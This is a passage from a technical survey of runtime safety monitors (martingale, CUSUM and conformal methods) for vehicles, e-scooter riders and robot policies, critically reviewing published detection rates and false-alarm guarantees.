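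Before any violation of the condition, the wealth exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. The stakes may depend on the raw states, which helps when the certificate fails only in certain regions. Giacobbe and colleagues tested a strategy that bases the stake on earlier results from nearby states. On three simulated control systems with changed dynamics, it raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for a strategy that weighted all past results equally. On 16 neural controllers with learned certificates, the rates were 43.1% and about 11%.

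Detection could take thousands of observations. When a heating system lost 8% of its power, the strategy detected the violation in all 50 runs, with a median delay of 3,043 observations. At a loss of 12%, the delay was 732. When a different controller lost 5% of its strength, every step violated the condition, but no strategy raised an alarm in more than 19 of 50 runs, so the absence of an alarm does not confirm that a certificate holds.

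### Barrier certificates and a robot policy

A barrier certificate B is the variety used for safety. It is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, a system that starts at B = 0.02 then has at most a 2% chance of ever becoming unsafe. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor certificates that a neural network has learned from data. Their bet multiplies the wealth by

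1 + λ_t · (B(x_{t+1}) − B(x_t)), with 0 ≤ λ_t ≤ 1/B(x_t).

The upper limit keeps the wealth from going negative, because B cannot fall below zero. The stake grows when B has recently been rising and is zero when B has mostly been falling.

Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, with 400 steps per run and a permitted false-alarm probability of 5%. When the certificate was valid, the alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting state. For two invalid certificates, the rate exceeded 5% from about four fifths of the starting states.

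An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer describes the system, but it does not predict an accident. Accidents can also happen without an alarm. In one of the two invalid cases, the researchers disturbed the system after step 100. With a threshold that started high and fell towards the end, 47% of runs raised an alarm, although none became unsafe. In the other case, 43% of runs became unsafe, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

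A final test used a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The policy controlled an arm in three household tasks, such as opening a drawer, while the researchers rotated its commands or pushed the arm's hand. The arm left a defined workspace, which counted as unsafe, in 83 of 180 runs (46.11%) without a stop and in 19 of 180 (10.56%) when it stopped at the alarm. It completed only 6.67% of tasks without the stop and 5.56% with it. In some of the missed cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to raise an alarm.

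These results used a threshold that was lower at the start of each run. This weakens the bound on the false-alarm probability from 10% to about 27%, though no fault-free run triggered an alarm. With a constant threshold, which keeps the 10% bound, 22.22% of the faulty runs became unsafe. The bound applies to each run separately, so a robot that performs a thousand tasks a day needs a much smaller permitted false-alarm probability per task.

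This approach requires someone to supply a certificate and measure the state it depends on. In the braking example, a certificate might depend on speed and distance to the obstacle. If the distance came from the same camera network that fails in heavy rain, the computed certificate could keep falling while the car approached a collision, and the monitor would not raise an alarm. The monitor would need a distance measurement that the rain does not affect in the same way.

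## Monitoring vehicles and other cyber-physical systems: designs and test results

In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos published two conformal monitors for camera-driven cars, and much of the later work on vehicles builds on or competes with these designs. Both monitors check camera images while a neural network uses the same images to brake or steer a simulated car. One computes several p-values from each frame, while the other computes one per frame and combines those from the most recent frames.

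### Two monitors for an emergency brake

The first design uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. It handles each frame as follows:

1. Draw N codes at random from the distribution and decode each one into an image.
2. Score each reconstruction by its squared difference from the frame, and rank the score among those of the 2,040 calibration images. This gives N p-values.
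3. Combine the N p-values with the simple mixture of power bets into one number, M_t.
4. Update the statistic S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln M_{t−1} − δ), and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold τ.

The last step is a CUSUM rule on the logarithmic scale. The constant δ lowers the statistic S towards zero on ordinary frames. With δ = 6, a frame raises S only if its M exceeds e^6, or about 400.

The second design scores a frame by its distance from the learned centre of a hypersphere, so each frame has one p-value. The monitor applies the same mixture to the last N p-values and raises an alarm when the logarithm of the result exceeds τ. Because old frames drop out of the window, the wealth cannot keep shrinking during a long nominal stretch, but weak evidence can build up over at most N frames. The mild fog in the earlier example would add 1.5 to log wealth over 20 frames, far below the thresholds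 of 16 and 17 for windows of that length.

### Results of the braking test

Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 braking episodes. In 108 of them the rain parameter stayed within the training range of 0 to 20, and in the other 92 it rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame and passed 20. For each design and each N, the table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms, or the faster setting if two tied.

| Design | N | False alarms in 108 episodes | Misses in 92 episodes | Mean delay (frames) | Median run time per frame (ms) |
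|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0 | 0 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18.7 | 37.4 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18.5 | 75.2 |
| Hypersphere | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20.9 | 2.2 |
| Hypersphere | 10 | 0 | 0 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Hypersphere | 20 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 | 2.2 |

Lower thresholds shortened the delays to between 12.0 and 17.9 frames and caused one or two false alarms. The hypersphere monitor with a 20-frame window was the best of these designs. Its delay was 13.3 frames, or two thirds of a second, and a car at 97 km/h travels 18 m in that time.

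The camera delivers a new image every 50 ms, and the autoencoder monitor with N = 20 cannot keep up, even on a desktop computer with a graphics card. Cai and Koutsoukos nevertheless describe all the run times as much smaller than the sampling period. Drawing 20 reconstructions instead of five shortened the detection delay by only about one frame.

The simulation stopped at the first alarm, so the results show how soon the monitors reacted to the rain, but not whether a safe controller could still have prevented the collision.

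### What zero false alarms can prove

If the true chance of a false alarm is q per episode, the chance of seeing none in 108 independent episodes is (1 − q)^108, which equals 5% when q is 2.7%. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.7%, or one false alarm in every 37 nominal braking episodes. By the same calculation, zero misses in 92 episodes is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.2%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n for n episodes without an event, so a developer would need about 30,000 episodes without a false alarm to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

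Even 2.7% may be too optimistic, because the calculation is valid only for a threshold fixed before the test. Cai and Koutsoukos chose δ and τ by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, and they don't mention using separate episodes for the search. If they searched on the same 200 episodes, some of the settings may have had no false alarms by luck.

Choosing the thresholds by search also leaves them without a martingale guarantee. The cited conformal theory limits how often a single p-value falls below a chosen level, but the alarm depends on a combination of many p-values.

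### Ten reconstructions of one frame

Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the reconstructions of a frame are exchangeable, so their p-values are independent and uniform. The reconstructions are exchangeable with one another, since the monitor draws them in the same way from the same distribution. But the p-values are independent only if the new scores are also exchangeable with the calibration scores, and ten reconstructions of one frame are not like ten separate nominal frames. If the frame shows an unfamiliar road sign, all ten reconstructions tend to be poor, so they do not provide ten separate pieces of evidence about the road.

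Suppose the draws differ so little that all ten p-values of a frame are 0.05. A single p-value of 0.05 gives a mixture value of 1.8, but ten of them together give about 2,100. If the ten p-values were always identical, about 11% of nominal frames would reach a value of 20, whereas Markov's inequality limits this to 5% for a fair bet.

The published thresholds show that the monitor's payoffs M_t were far from fair. If each M_t were a fair payoff given the past, a threshold of τ on the logarithmic scale would guarantee an average run length of at least e^τ frames. With N = 5 and τ = 42, that is 1.7 × 10^18 frames, or 2.8 billion years of video. With these settings, the monitor raised two false alarms in 108 episodes, which is about 13 minutes of video if each episode lasted seven seconds, like the published example.

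False alarms also have causes other than resampling. The hypersphere monitor uses each frame's p-value only once per window, and with N = 20 and τ = 16 it still raised a false alarm in the same 13 minutes. The chance of that would have been below 0.2% if the p-values had been independent and uniform. But neighbouring frames are correlated, and the p-value formula can give exactly zero.

Resampling reduces the effect of an unlucky draw from the autoencoder. Averaging the ten reconstruction errors and ranking the result against averages computed the same way for the calibration images would give the same benefit and count the frame only once.

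### Painted lines on the road

In a second test, Cai and Koutsoukos monitored a network that steers directly from camera images. An attacker can lead the network off course by painting black lines on the simulated road. The researchers trained both monitors on 506 images without such lines, calibrated them on 127 more, and ran 105 right-turn episodes with lines in various positions. The car crashed in 69 episodes, and the monitors detected the lines in all 105.

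This is good evidence that the monitors detect the lines as unusual, but the researchers report no test episodes without lines, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every drive would have scored the same. The training images also covered only two kinds of weather, both at noon, so dusk or a wet road might set off the alarm too. In 36 of the episodes, the monitors correctly detected the lines but no crash followed.

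### Finding out which feature changed

An alarm is more useful if it indicates the cause. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, looked for the cause in the autoencoder's code rather than its reconstruction. A β-VAE is a variational autoencoder with an extra training penalty that encourages each number in the code to respond to a different feature of the image. They used a code of 30 numbers and selected the five that varied most when rain or brightness changed. The score measures how far the distributions of these five are from a standard Gaussian.

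The monitor computes the simple mixture martingale over a sliding window of 20 frames and applies a CUSUM rule to its logarithm, combining parts of both 2020 designs. Two smaller monitors run alongside it, one using the single number most sensitive to rain and the other using the one most sensitive to brightness. The researchers again tuned the thresholds on trial runs, so the martingale combines evidence but provides no guarantee about false alarms.

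The test ran a main monitor, a rain monitor and a brightness monitor on a simulated car moving at 0.5 m/s, with 13 frames a second. When the rain increased, the main monitor and the rain monitor raised alarms, but the brightness monitor did not. On an unfamiliar road in familiar weather, only the main monitor raised an alarm, correctly suggesting a cause other than rain or brightness. The steering then passed to the simulator's autopilot, which does not depend on the camera.

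Over four kinds of change, the new score had an average detection delay of 12.6 frames, slower than an older hypersphere score (11) and slightly faster than an older reconstruction score (13). On one processor core, the main monitor took 74 ms per frame, just within the 77 ms between frames, while the hypersphere score took 41 ms. Using all 30 numbers took about 400 ms. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran each of five test scenes 20 times, which provides little evidence of how the monitor would perform in other scenes.

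Another test used real street photographs, taken twice a second. The training scenes contained both pedestrians and traffic, and the test scene lacked one or the other. The monitor flagged all but the first five of the test scene's 70 images, a delay of 2.5 seconds. The nominal test was a single scene of 30 images, and an almost empty street is rarely a hazard, so this test shows that the method can run on real images but not that its alarms would be useful.

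### Changes that no single frame reveals

If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture, every frame may look normal. In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) found that both the 2020 autoencoder monitor and the β-VAE monitor performed poorly on frozen video. Both score frames one at a time, so their scores contain no information about motion.

CODiT, short for conformal out-of-distribution detection in time-series data, scores a window of 16 frames. It applies a randomly chosen alteration to the window, such as reversing the frames, shuffling them or skipping every second one. A network trained on nominal driving then predicts the alteration, and its prediction error is the score. In a frozen video, a reversed window is identical to the original, so the network cannot distinguish them.

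The method uses no martingale. It repeats the procedure n times per window and combines the p-values with Fisher's method:

combined p-value = t · Σ (−ln t)^i / i!, with i from 0 to n − 1,

where t is the product of the n p-values. If the p-values are independent and uniform, the result is uniform too, and the monitor raises an alarm when it falls below a chosen level. Evidence from one window does not carry over to the next.

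Kaur and colleagues compared four monitors on 27 simulated drives, using image-editing software to add weather and darkness. AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a random nominal window as more normal than a random changed one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Delay is the average number of windows before detection when the threshold is set so that 5% of nominal windows cause a false alarm.

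| Change | 2020 autoencoder: AUROC, delay | β-VAE: AUROC, delay | Optical flow: AUROC, delay | CODiT: AUROC, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52%, 33.1 | 41%, 19.7 | 86%, 5.4 | 99.7%, 0 |
| Snow | 53%, not given | 98%, 0.3 | 96%, 0 | 97%, 0 |
| Night | 51%, 72.8 | 96%, 4.1 | 75%, 85.4 | 99%, 1.4 |

The optical-flow monitor comes from another research group and analyses apparent motion between frames. It has no false-alarm guarantee.

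A monitor that flagged 5% of windows at random would need about 20 windows to raise an alarm. The 2020 autoencoder was slower than that in fog and at night, so it was of no use in this test. The β-VAE monitor detected snow almost at once, but its AUROC in fog was 41%, meaning that it tended to score foggy windows as more normal than clear ones. Fog removes detail from images, which may make them simpler for these networks to process. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning method, and its versions of the other monitors may not be as well tuned as the originals. Even so, the results suggest that the perfect detection of simulated rain in 2020 may not carry over to other weather.

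CODiT's guarantee has a weakness similar to that of resampled frames. The proof assumes that the n p-values of a window are independent, but they all come from the same window. If a window had a p-value of 0.1 under each of 20 alterations, Fisher's formula would combine them into about 0.000005, although one nominal window in ten might be this unusual. The effect may be small in practice, since the average false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level on real driving videos with n = 5.

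The guarantee also covers only one window. Kaur and colleagues point out that extending it to a sequence would require a fresh calibration set for every window, which is impractical, so they reuse the same set. A system that runs for hours would still need a rule for accumulating evidence across windows.

CODiT can also detect a car skidding sideways, which is hardly visible in single frames. On 34 nominal and 100 skidding drives from real video, its AUROC was 91% with five kinds of alteration and n = 5. Each p-value takes about 3 ms, so calculating 20 one after another takes about 60 ms.

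### Warning of the harm instead of the unfamiliar input

Some recent monitors predict safety violations instead of testing whether the data have changed. The monitor in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a vehicle is about to break a stated safety rule, such as keeping at least 0.3 m from every wall. In this example, a network predicts the vehicle's next five positions, and the monitor subtracts 0.3 m from the smallest predicted distance to a wall. It raises an alarm if the result is below a margin C_t, a quantile of its earlier prediction errors.

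Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the margin instead of assuming exchangeable data. After every step it updates the permitted error rate:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers δ_t, which widens the margin. In the long run the share of misses approaches δ under any distribution shift. The researchers used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Over 200 steps, the longest run in one of their tests, the theorem guarantees that the margin covers the error only 79.5% of the time on average. The misses could also all fall just before a collision. This is a weaker promise than a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it survives the changes that a test of exchangeability is supposed to detect.

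The monitor also retrains its predictor on situations where the errors were large. The table compares the predictor alone with the full monitor in two simulations, one of an F1Tenth car (a small autonomous racing car that uses a laser scanner) and one of a race car among five other vehicles. The longest possible warning is five steps.

| Test | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct | Warning (steps) |
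|---|---|---|---|
| F1Tenth, five laser rays missing | 48% → 94% | 100% → 76% | 2.9 → 4.8 |
| F1Tenth, strong sensor noise | 79% → 98% | 97% → 79% | 4.0 → 4.9 |
| Race car, five other vehicles | 82% → 98% | 71% → 59% | 4.2 → 4.9 |

The extra warnings came with more false alarms, and in the last test 41% of the alarms were wrong. The retraining relied on examples of the changed conditions, so these figures do not show how well the monitor would perform when it first encounters a new fault. The monitor also needs error-free data on the vehicle's position and the obstacles, which the camera network in the rain example could not supply.

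Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, also predict harm, but they limit missed warnings instead of false alarms. A test pilot moves the rudder one way and then the other in an aircraft whose exact dynamics are unknown. The monitor has to warn the pilot 0.25 seconds before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. It predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, compares it with simulated safe and unsafe flights, and calibrates its threshold on 50 unsafe ones. The monitor doesn't use a martingale because it is meant to assess present risk rather than accumulate evidence of a lasting change.

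Feldman and colleagues built ten such monitors and tested them on 500 simulated flights. The share of unsafe flights without a timely warning stayed below the chosen maximum. However, a 0.25-second warning is close to a person's simple reaction time, so a pilot might only begin to respond as the aircraft reached the safety limit. Developers have yet to show that such a warning helps in a real aircraft.

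Engineers who have a probabilistic model of the system can bet directly against its predictions. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes monitors that test how a system moves from one state to the next, given its current state and action. Like the certificate monitor of Giacobbe and colleagues, these monitors do not use conformal p-values or assume exchangeable data, but engineers must specify which transitions count as nominal.

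### Tests on real machines

Evidence from physical equipment is much scarcer. *Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection* (2018) uses an additive conformal martingale to detect a compressor failure in a real heat pump. Each p-value adds to or subtracts from the martingale's value instead of multiplying it, so the value can fall below zero and Ville's inequality does not apply directly. A single detected failure shows that detection is possible, but it is not enough to estimate how often the monitor would miss one.

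The most informative recent test monitors riders rather than a vehicle's control system. *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control* (Capuccini and Pai, 2026) used 141 rides by 25 people on an instrumented e-scooter. The riders were sober on 45 rides and had target blood alcohol levels of 0.05% on 50 and 0.08% on 46. Once a second, a model computes an impairment score from the last ten seconds of acceleration, rotation and throttle data. The monitor keeps a running average of the scores, which is pulled towards the sober average early in the ride.

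Successive ten-second windows share nine seconds of data, so their scores are far from exchangeable. Capuccini and Pai therefore calibrate on whole rides, as engineers can with robot episodes, and set the threshold from the highest running average in each sober ride. With at least 43 calibration rides, the lowest false-alarm probability they can guarantee is 1/44, or 2.3% per ride.

At this level the monitor detected 91% of the rides at the higher alcohol level and 50% at the lower one. The median times to an alarm were 25 and 27 seconds, including the first ten seconds needed to fill a window. One cycle took 262 ms on a small embedded processor, well within the one second available.

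The researchers also fed the scores to a simple jumper and tested two thresholds for its wealth, the usual 1/α from Ville's inequality and one recalibrated from the peak wealth in sober rides. Methods that ignored the dependence between windows exceeded their false-alarm bounds. The jumper with the recalibrated threshold met its bounds except at a target of 10%, where the observed rate was 11%, a difference of one ride. A martingale can therefore still be used to combine scores when its theoretical threshold fails, but here its detection performance was worse than the running average's.

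Capuccini and Pai mention two earlier uses of martingales on real movement data. One study looked for anomalies in flight behaviour but did not discuss the dependence between readings or report the false alarm rate. In the other, their own work on satellite positions of e-scooters, they shuffled readings in a buffer to make them exchangeable, which delayed detection considerably.

The experiment doesn't show how well the e-scooter monitor would work in traffic. Participants rode indoors at no more than 7 km/h. They always progressed from sober to the highest alcohol level, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between rides. The monitor also subtracts an average calculated from each rider's other rides, most of which took place after drinking, whereas a customer's earlier rides would presumably be mostly sober. With only 45 sober rides, the upper end of the confidence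 interval for the false-alarm rate was two to three times the bound at the strictest settings.

The guarantee also applies to each ride separately. Europeans took 312 million trips on shared e-scooters and similar vehicles in 2025. If the riders had all been sober, a false-alarm rate of 2.3% would have meant about 7 million false alarms. Lowering the guaranteed rate to one in 10,000 rides would take at least 9,999 sober calibration rides.

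## Monitoring robot manipulation episodes: accumulated evidence or a time-varying threshold

A robot arm that puts away dishes works in episodes, so engineers can calibrate its monitor on whole episodes, as Capuccini and Pai did with scooter rides. Each episode lasts seconds to minutes. The arm typically follows a vision-language-action policy, which plans a short chunk of actions, carries out the first few, and plans again. At each planning step, the monitor computes a score from the policy's inputs, internal activations or planned actions. A high score suggests that the task is going wrong.

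Successful episodes are easy to record, but failures are costly and sometimes dangerous to provoke, and no collection contains every way of failing. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) inspected simulated episodes from three policies and found three recurring kinds of failure: the robot repeatedly grasps at an object, comes almost to a stop, or makes large movements that achieve nothing. Accumulating evidence suits these failures because all three can last for many steps. A threshold on each score is better suited to an event such as a dropped cup, which may raise the score only for a moment.

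### Bands set from successful episodes

A conformal band is set from the average and spread of successful episodes' scores at each time step, and it flags a new successful episode with probability at most α. The detector FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, computes the average from one part of the successful episodes and the width from the rest. An average fits the episodes used to compute it better than it fits new ones, so computing the width from those same episodes would make the band slightly too narrow.

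A simpler method takes the 1 − α quantile of the scores at each step separately. This controls false alarms at each step but not over a whole episode. In FIPER's tests, averaged over values of α from 1% to 10%, separate quantiles caught 92% of failures but flagged 35% of successful episodes. The band caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful episodes. The band's false alarm rate still exceeds the permitted rate, probably because the test included successes in conditions that the calibration episodes did not cover, such as blocks of a different size.

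Many detectors from 2025 and 2026 use such bands and differ mainly in their scores. *Foresight* predicts how the scene should change under the planned actions and trains a second network to recognise failing episodes from these predictions. On simulated household tasks that take 8,557 steps on average, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best older method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The 0.78 is the best result across several values of α, so it does not describe performance at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance.

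For training, *SAFE* labels every step of a failed episode as a failure, including the early steps in which the robot was still doing well. In 15% of the training episodes, Ma and colleagues instead marked the moment when the robot first went off course. This raised the AUROC for individual steps on new tasks from 77% to 91% for one policy, but brought no improvement on new tasks for another, which plans a single action at a time.

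In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) use constant thresholds because their episodes vary too much in length to be compared time step by time step. One of their scores measures how far the policy's internal activations are from those on its training data. The other measures how much each new plan disagrees with the unexecuted part of the previous one. They smooth the disagreement score by keeping 90% of its previous value and adding 10% of the new one, and found that good detection rates required this much smoothing.

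Smoothing is a limited form of accumulation. It reduces noise, so the threshold can be lower, but a lasting one-unit rise in the score never lifts the smoothed score by more than one unit, whereas a CUSUM keeps adding the rise for as long as it lasts.

### Ways of accumulating within an episode

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) presented an early monitor that accumulates evidence over an episode. At each step, it samples many plans, measures how far their distribution has moved from that of the previous plans, and adds this distance to a running total. FIPER's tests compared such totals with sums over a short recent window. The running totals sometimes classified episodes more accurately but raised alarms much later. They worked best on tasks where failures last much longer than successes, because a sum of positive scores grows with time even when nothing is wrong.

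A CUSUM avoids most of this growth by subtracting an allowance at every step. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, describes SafeContract, a toolkit that monitors a robot's motor commands without access to the policy. It turns the commands into conformal p-values and updates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + 1[p_t < α] − α),

where 1[p_t < α] is 1 if the p-value is below α and 0 otherwise. An alarm follows when S_t exceeds a threshold h. With α = 0.05, a p-value below 0.05 adds 0.95 and any other subtracts 0.05.

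Gupta states that the rule has formal false-alarm bounds, but reports neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection delay for it. The formula allows only a weak bound. On nominal data, 5% of the p-values fall below 0.05, so the allowance exactly cancels their effect and the average change in S is 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.05 = 0. S therefore has no downward drift. If the p-values are independent and h is 5, a false alarm comes after about 600 steps on average, and doubling h only quadruples that time.

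Subtracting 0.10 instead of 0.05 would fix the rule. It would then be the logarithm of an ordinary conformal CUSUM whose betting function equals 3.43 for p-values below 0.05 and 0.87 for all others. The average run length would be at least e^(1.37h), which is about 950 steps for h = 5 and 900,000 for h = 10. However, S would tend to rise only if a fault pushed more than 10% of the p-values below 0.05. Both calculations assume independent p-values, but consecutive motor commands are strongly correlated.

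Gupta's experiments test other measures, computed over whole simulated episodes. The frequency of direction changes in the commands separated failures from successes well, with AUROCs of 93%, 79% and 91% for three policies. The number of speed-limit violations, a common safety check, had AUROCs of only 41% to 69%.

A score can also accumulate evidence by itself. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's activations to estimate the fraction of the task that remains, then subtracts the fraction that should remain by that time. Suppose a task normally takes 100 steps and the robot gets stuck halfway. At step 80 the estimate is still 0.5 when it should be 0.2, so the score is 0.3. It grows by 0.01 with every further step, so a constant threshold reacts to stalling much as a CUSUM would. On six real tasks, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.78.

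### Calibrating the peak of a CUSUM

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine a CUSUM with conformal calibration in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*. Their policies use flow matching, which turns random noise into a chunk of actions through a series of small steps. If only one action suits the situation, the path from noise to action is nearly straight. If several actions would work, or the scene is unfamiliar, the path tends to bend. The score z_t is the sum of the changes in velocity along the path, divided by the average speed. It takes almost no extra computation because the policy already calculates the path.

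The monitor updates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − μ_0 − 0.25σ),

where μ_0 and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in successful episodes. No betting function is involved, so the earlier martingale bounds do not apply. The threshold comes from whole episodes:

1. Record M successful episodes with the same policy and the same mix of tasks as in later use.
2. Run the CUSUM on each episode, starting from zero, and keep only its highest value.
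3. Sort the M peaks and set the threshold to the ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. Restart the CUSUM at zero in every new episode, and raise an alarm when it exceeds the threshold.

With 50 episodes and α = 0.1, step 3 gives 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest peak. The guarantee comes from the new episode's rank, as it does with a constant threshold on each episode's largest score. Five of the 51 possible ranks lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%.

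The argument only requires the episodes to be exchangeable, so the steps within an episode can be dependent. A shadow that raises ten scores in a row can produce a high peak, but the calibration episodes contain such shadows too, and their peaks raise the threshold. The argument also works for any other statistic that reduces an episode to one number, such as the peak wealth of a conformal martingale.

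Rao and colleagues estimate μ_0 and σ from the same 50 episodes that supply the peaks. This slightly breaks the symmetry between those episodes and the new one, which isn't used in the estimates. Using separate episodes for the estimates would restore the exact guarantee, but the effect of reusing the same ones seems small. In tests with four policies on two sets of simulated tasks, the average false-alarm rates were between 9.4% and 10.1%.

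### What the calibration does not cover

The 9.8% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 50 episodes, about one set in 20 gives a threshold whose actual false-alarm rate is above 17%. As with the scooter rides, the number of episodes also limits how strict the guarantee can be. With 50, the lowest possible level is 1/51, or about 2%. FIPER's evaluation includes levels down to 1%, but it had ten successful episodes for each of its two real-world tasks, which cannot support a level below 9%.

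The false alarm rate is also an average over tasks. If the calibration set mixes short and long tasks, the long ones give the CUSUM more time to climb, so they may cause most of the false alarms. An operator who needs a rate of at most 10% on every task has to calibrate each task separately.

A new task, a retrained policy or a moved camera can make the old peaks irrelevant. Ma and colleagues set their band on three tasks and apply it to seven others, where the conformal guarantee no longer holds. Their results on those seven tasks show how well the method transfers.

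Like a band, the threshold does not suit an endless stream. The risk of a false alarm also recurs in every episode, so 200 successful episodes a day would produce about 20 false alarms.

Resetting the accumulated evidence to zero at the start of each episode discards signs of slow deterioration from earlier episodes. A worn gripper may raise the peak evidence slightly in every episode without pushing it over the threshold. To catch such wear, engineers can feed each episode's peak to a conformal martingale.

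### Detection rates and episode length

Rao and colleagues ran the same CUSUM on nine scores, each with its own calibrated threshold. The table shows the share of failures detected at a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The two middle columns are for one policy, π0.5, and also give the median number of planning steps between the alarm and the end of the failed episode.

| Score | LIBERO tabletop tasks | RoboCasa kitchen tasks | Average of eight tests |
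|---|---|---|---|
| Bending of the path | 85%, 19 steps | 49%, 21 steps | 66% |
| *SAFE* | 80%, 19 steps | 83%, 18 steps | 68% |
| Change between successive plans | 90%, 22 steps | 6%, 27 steps | 60% |
| FIPER | 81%, 19 steps | 33%, 21 steps | 55% |

The bending score did almost as well as SAFE, which in this test learned from 16 failed and 16 successful episodes. The third score did very poorly on the kitchen tasks because the policy finished each plan before making a new one, so consecutive plans had no overlap to compare.

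A 10% false-alarm rate is high for a reliable robot. With the bending score, the 1,878 successes and 58 failures on the tabletop tasks would produce about 182 false alarms and 49 correct ones. Some of the false alarms followed real mistakes, such as a missed grasp from which the robot recovered. Many of the missed failures had no unusual scores to accumulate. In one, the robot misunderstood the instruction and confidently turned on the wrong burner.

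Rao and colleagues count steps back from the end of the episode, so the step counts are not detection delays. A detection delay should start at the failure time, which *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines as the moment of an obvious mistake, or of a stall that calls for intervention. A failed episode usually runs until the simulator's time limit, long after the mistake. In one example Rao and colleagues describe, a pitcher slipped from the gripper at about the 21st planning step, and the alarm came several steps later.

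The time limit is also central to their objection to bands. On the tabletop tasks, successful episodes lasted 15.5 planning steps on average, while failures ran to the limit of 28, 30 or 52. The longest of 50 successful episodes typically lasted 38 or 39 steps, and 53% of the failures lasted longer than the longest success. To extend a band that far, engineers usually repeat each successful episode's last score, so the late part of the band is flat and is not based on real data.

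This does not undermine the guarantee, which covers only successful episodes, few of which last that long. But it may leave the band at a poorly chosen height late in an episode, when many failures are still in progress. Using a CUSUM peak does not require episodes to be aligned in time or padded.

An episode that runs longer than nearly all successful ones is suspicious whatever its scores. A timer that raises an alarm when an episode runs longer than the 46th shortest of 50 successes has the same 10% bound. None of the nine detectors is a timer, so the results do not show how much the scores add to elapsed time alone. The results also do not show that a CUSUM works better than a band, because every score went through the same CUSUM.

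### Two made-up episodes

If the scores in successful 40-step episodes are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at every step, a band at 2.8 flags about 10% of these episodes. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of about 6.3 flags about the same share.

In one failed episode, the robot knocks over a glass, and the score is 5 at step 20. In another, the gripper begins to slip, and the score is 1 from step 20 onwards. For simplicity, all other scores are 0.

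| Monitor | Score of 5 at step 20 only | Score of 1 from step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Band at 2.8 | Alarm at step 20 | No alarm |
| CUSUM with threshold 6.3 | Reaches 4.75, no alarm | Alarm at step 28 |

After the glass falls, the CUSUM rises to 4.75 and then returns to zero over the next 19 steps. If the high score lasted two steps, the CUSUM would reach 9.5 and raise an alarm only one step after the band. The band therefore has an advantage when an event is very brief or when a single step matters.

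The slipping gripper raises the CUSUM by 0.75 at every step, taking it past 6.3 at the ninth. With ordinary noise added to the scores, the band would also have about a 54% chance of raising an alarm over the remaining 21 steps, because a fluctuation can lift a score above 2.8.

Correlation between scores makes the CUSUM slower to detect failures. Suppose that in one successful episode out of five, dim light keeps every score at 0.5. The CUSUM then gains 0.25 per step and ends such an episode at 10, so the calibrated threshold has to be about 10 or more. With that threshold, the CUSUM takes 14 steps instead of nine to detect the slipping gripper. The band needs less adjustment here, because dim light raises each score by only half a standard deviation.

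A band is better for abrupt faults, particularly if the task follows a regular timetable and the score normally peaks at known moments, such as each grasp. It is also better when harm can follow within a few steps. Cao and colleagues found that their accumulating monitor of barrier certificates missed some faults because they drove an arm out of its workspace too quickly. A CUSUM suits stalls, repeated attempts and gradual loss of control, as well as tasks whose length varies widely.

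Engineers can also run both monitors and raise an alarm when either one does, but the two false-alarm probabilities may then add up. To keep the total within 10%, they can calibrate each monitor at 5%. For a CUSUM with 50 calibration episodes, that means using the second-largest peak as the threshold. Seligmann and colleagues combine their two scores this way and claim no formal safety guarantee. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores exceed their thresholds. This needs no correction, because it cannot raise more false alarms than either score alone, but it misses failures that show up in only one score.

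## Deciding what an alarm means and how to respond

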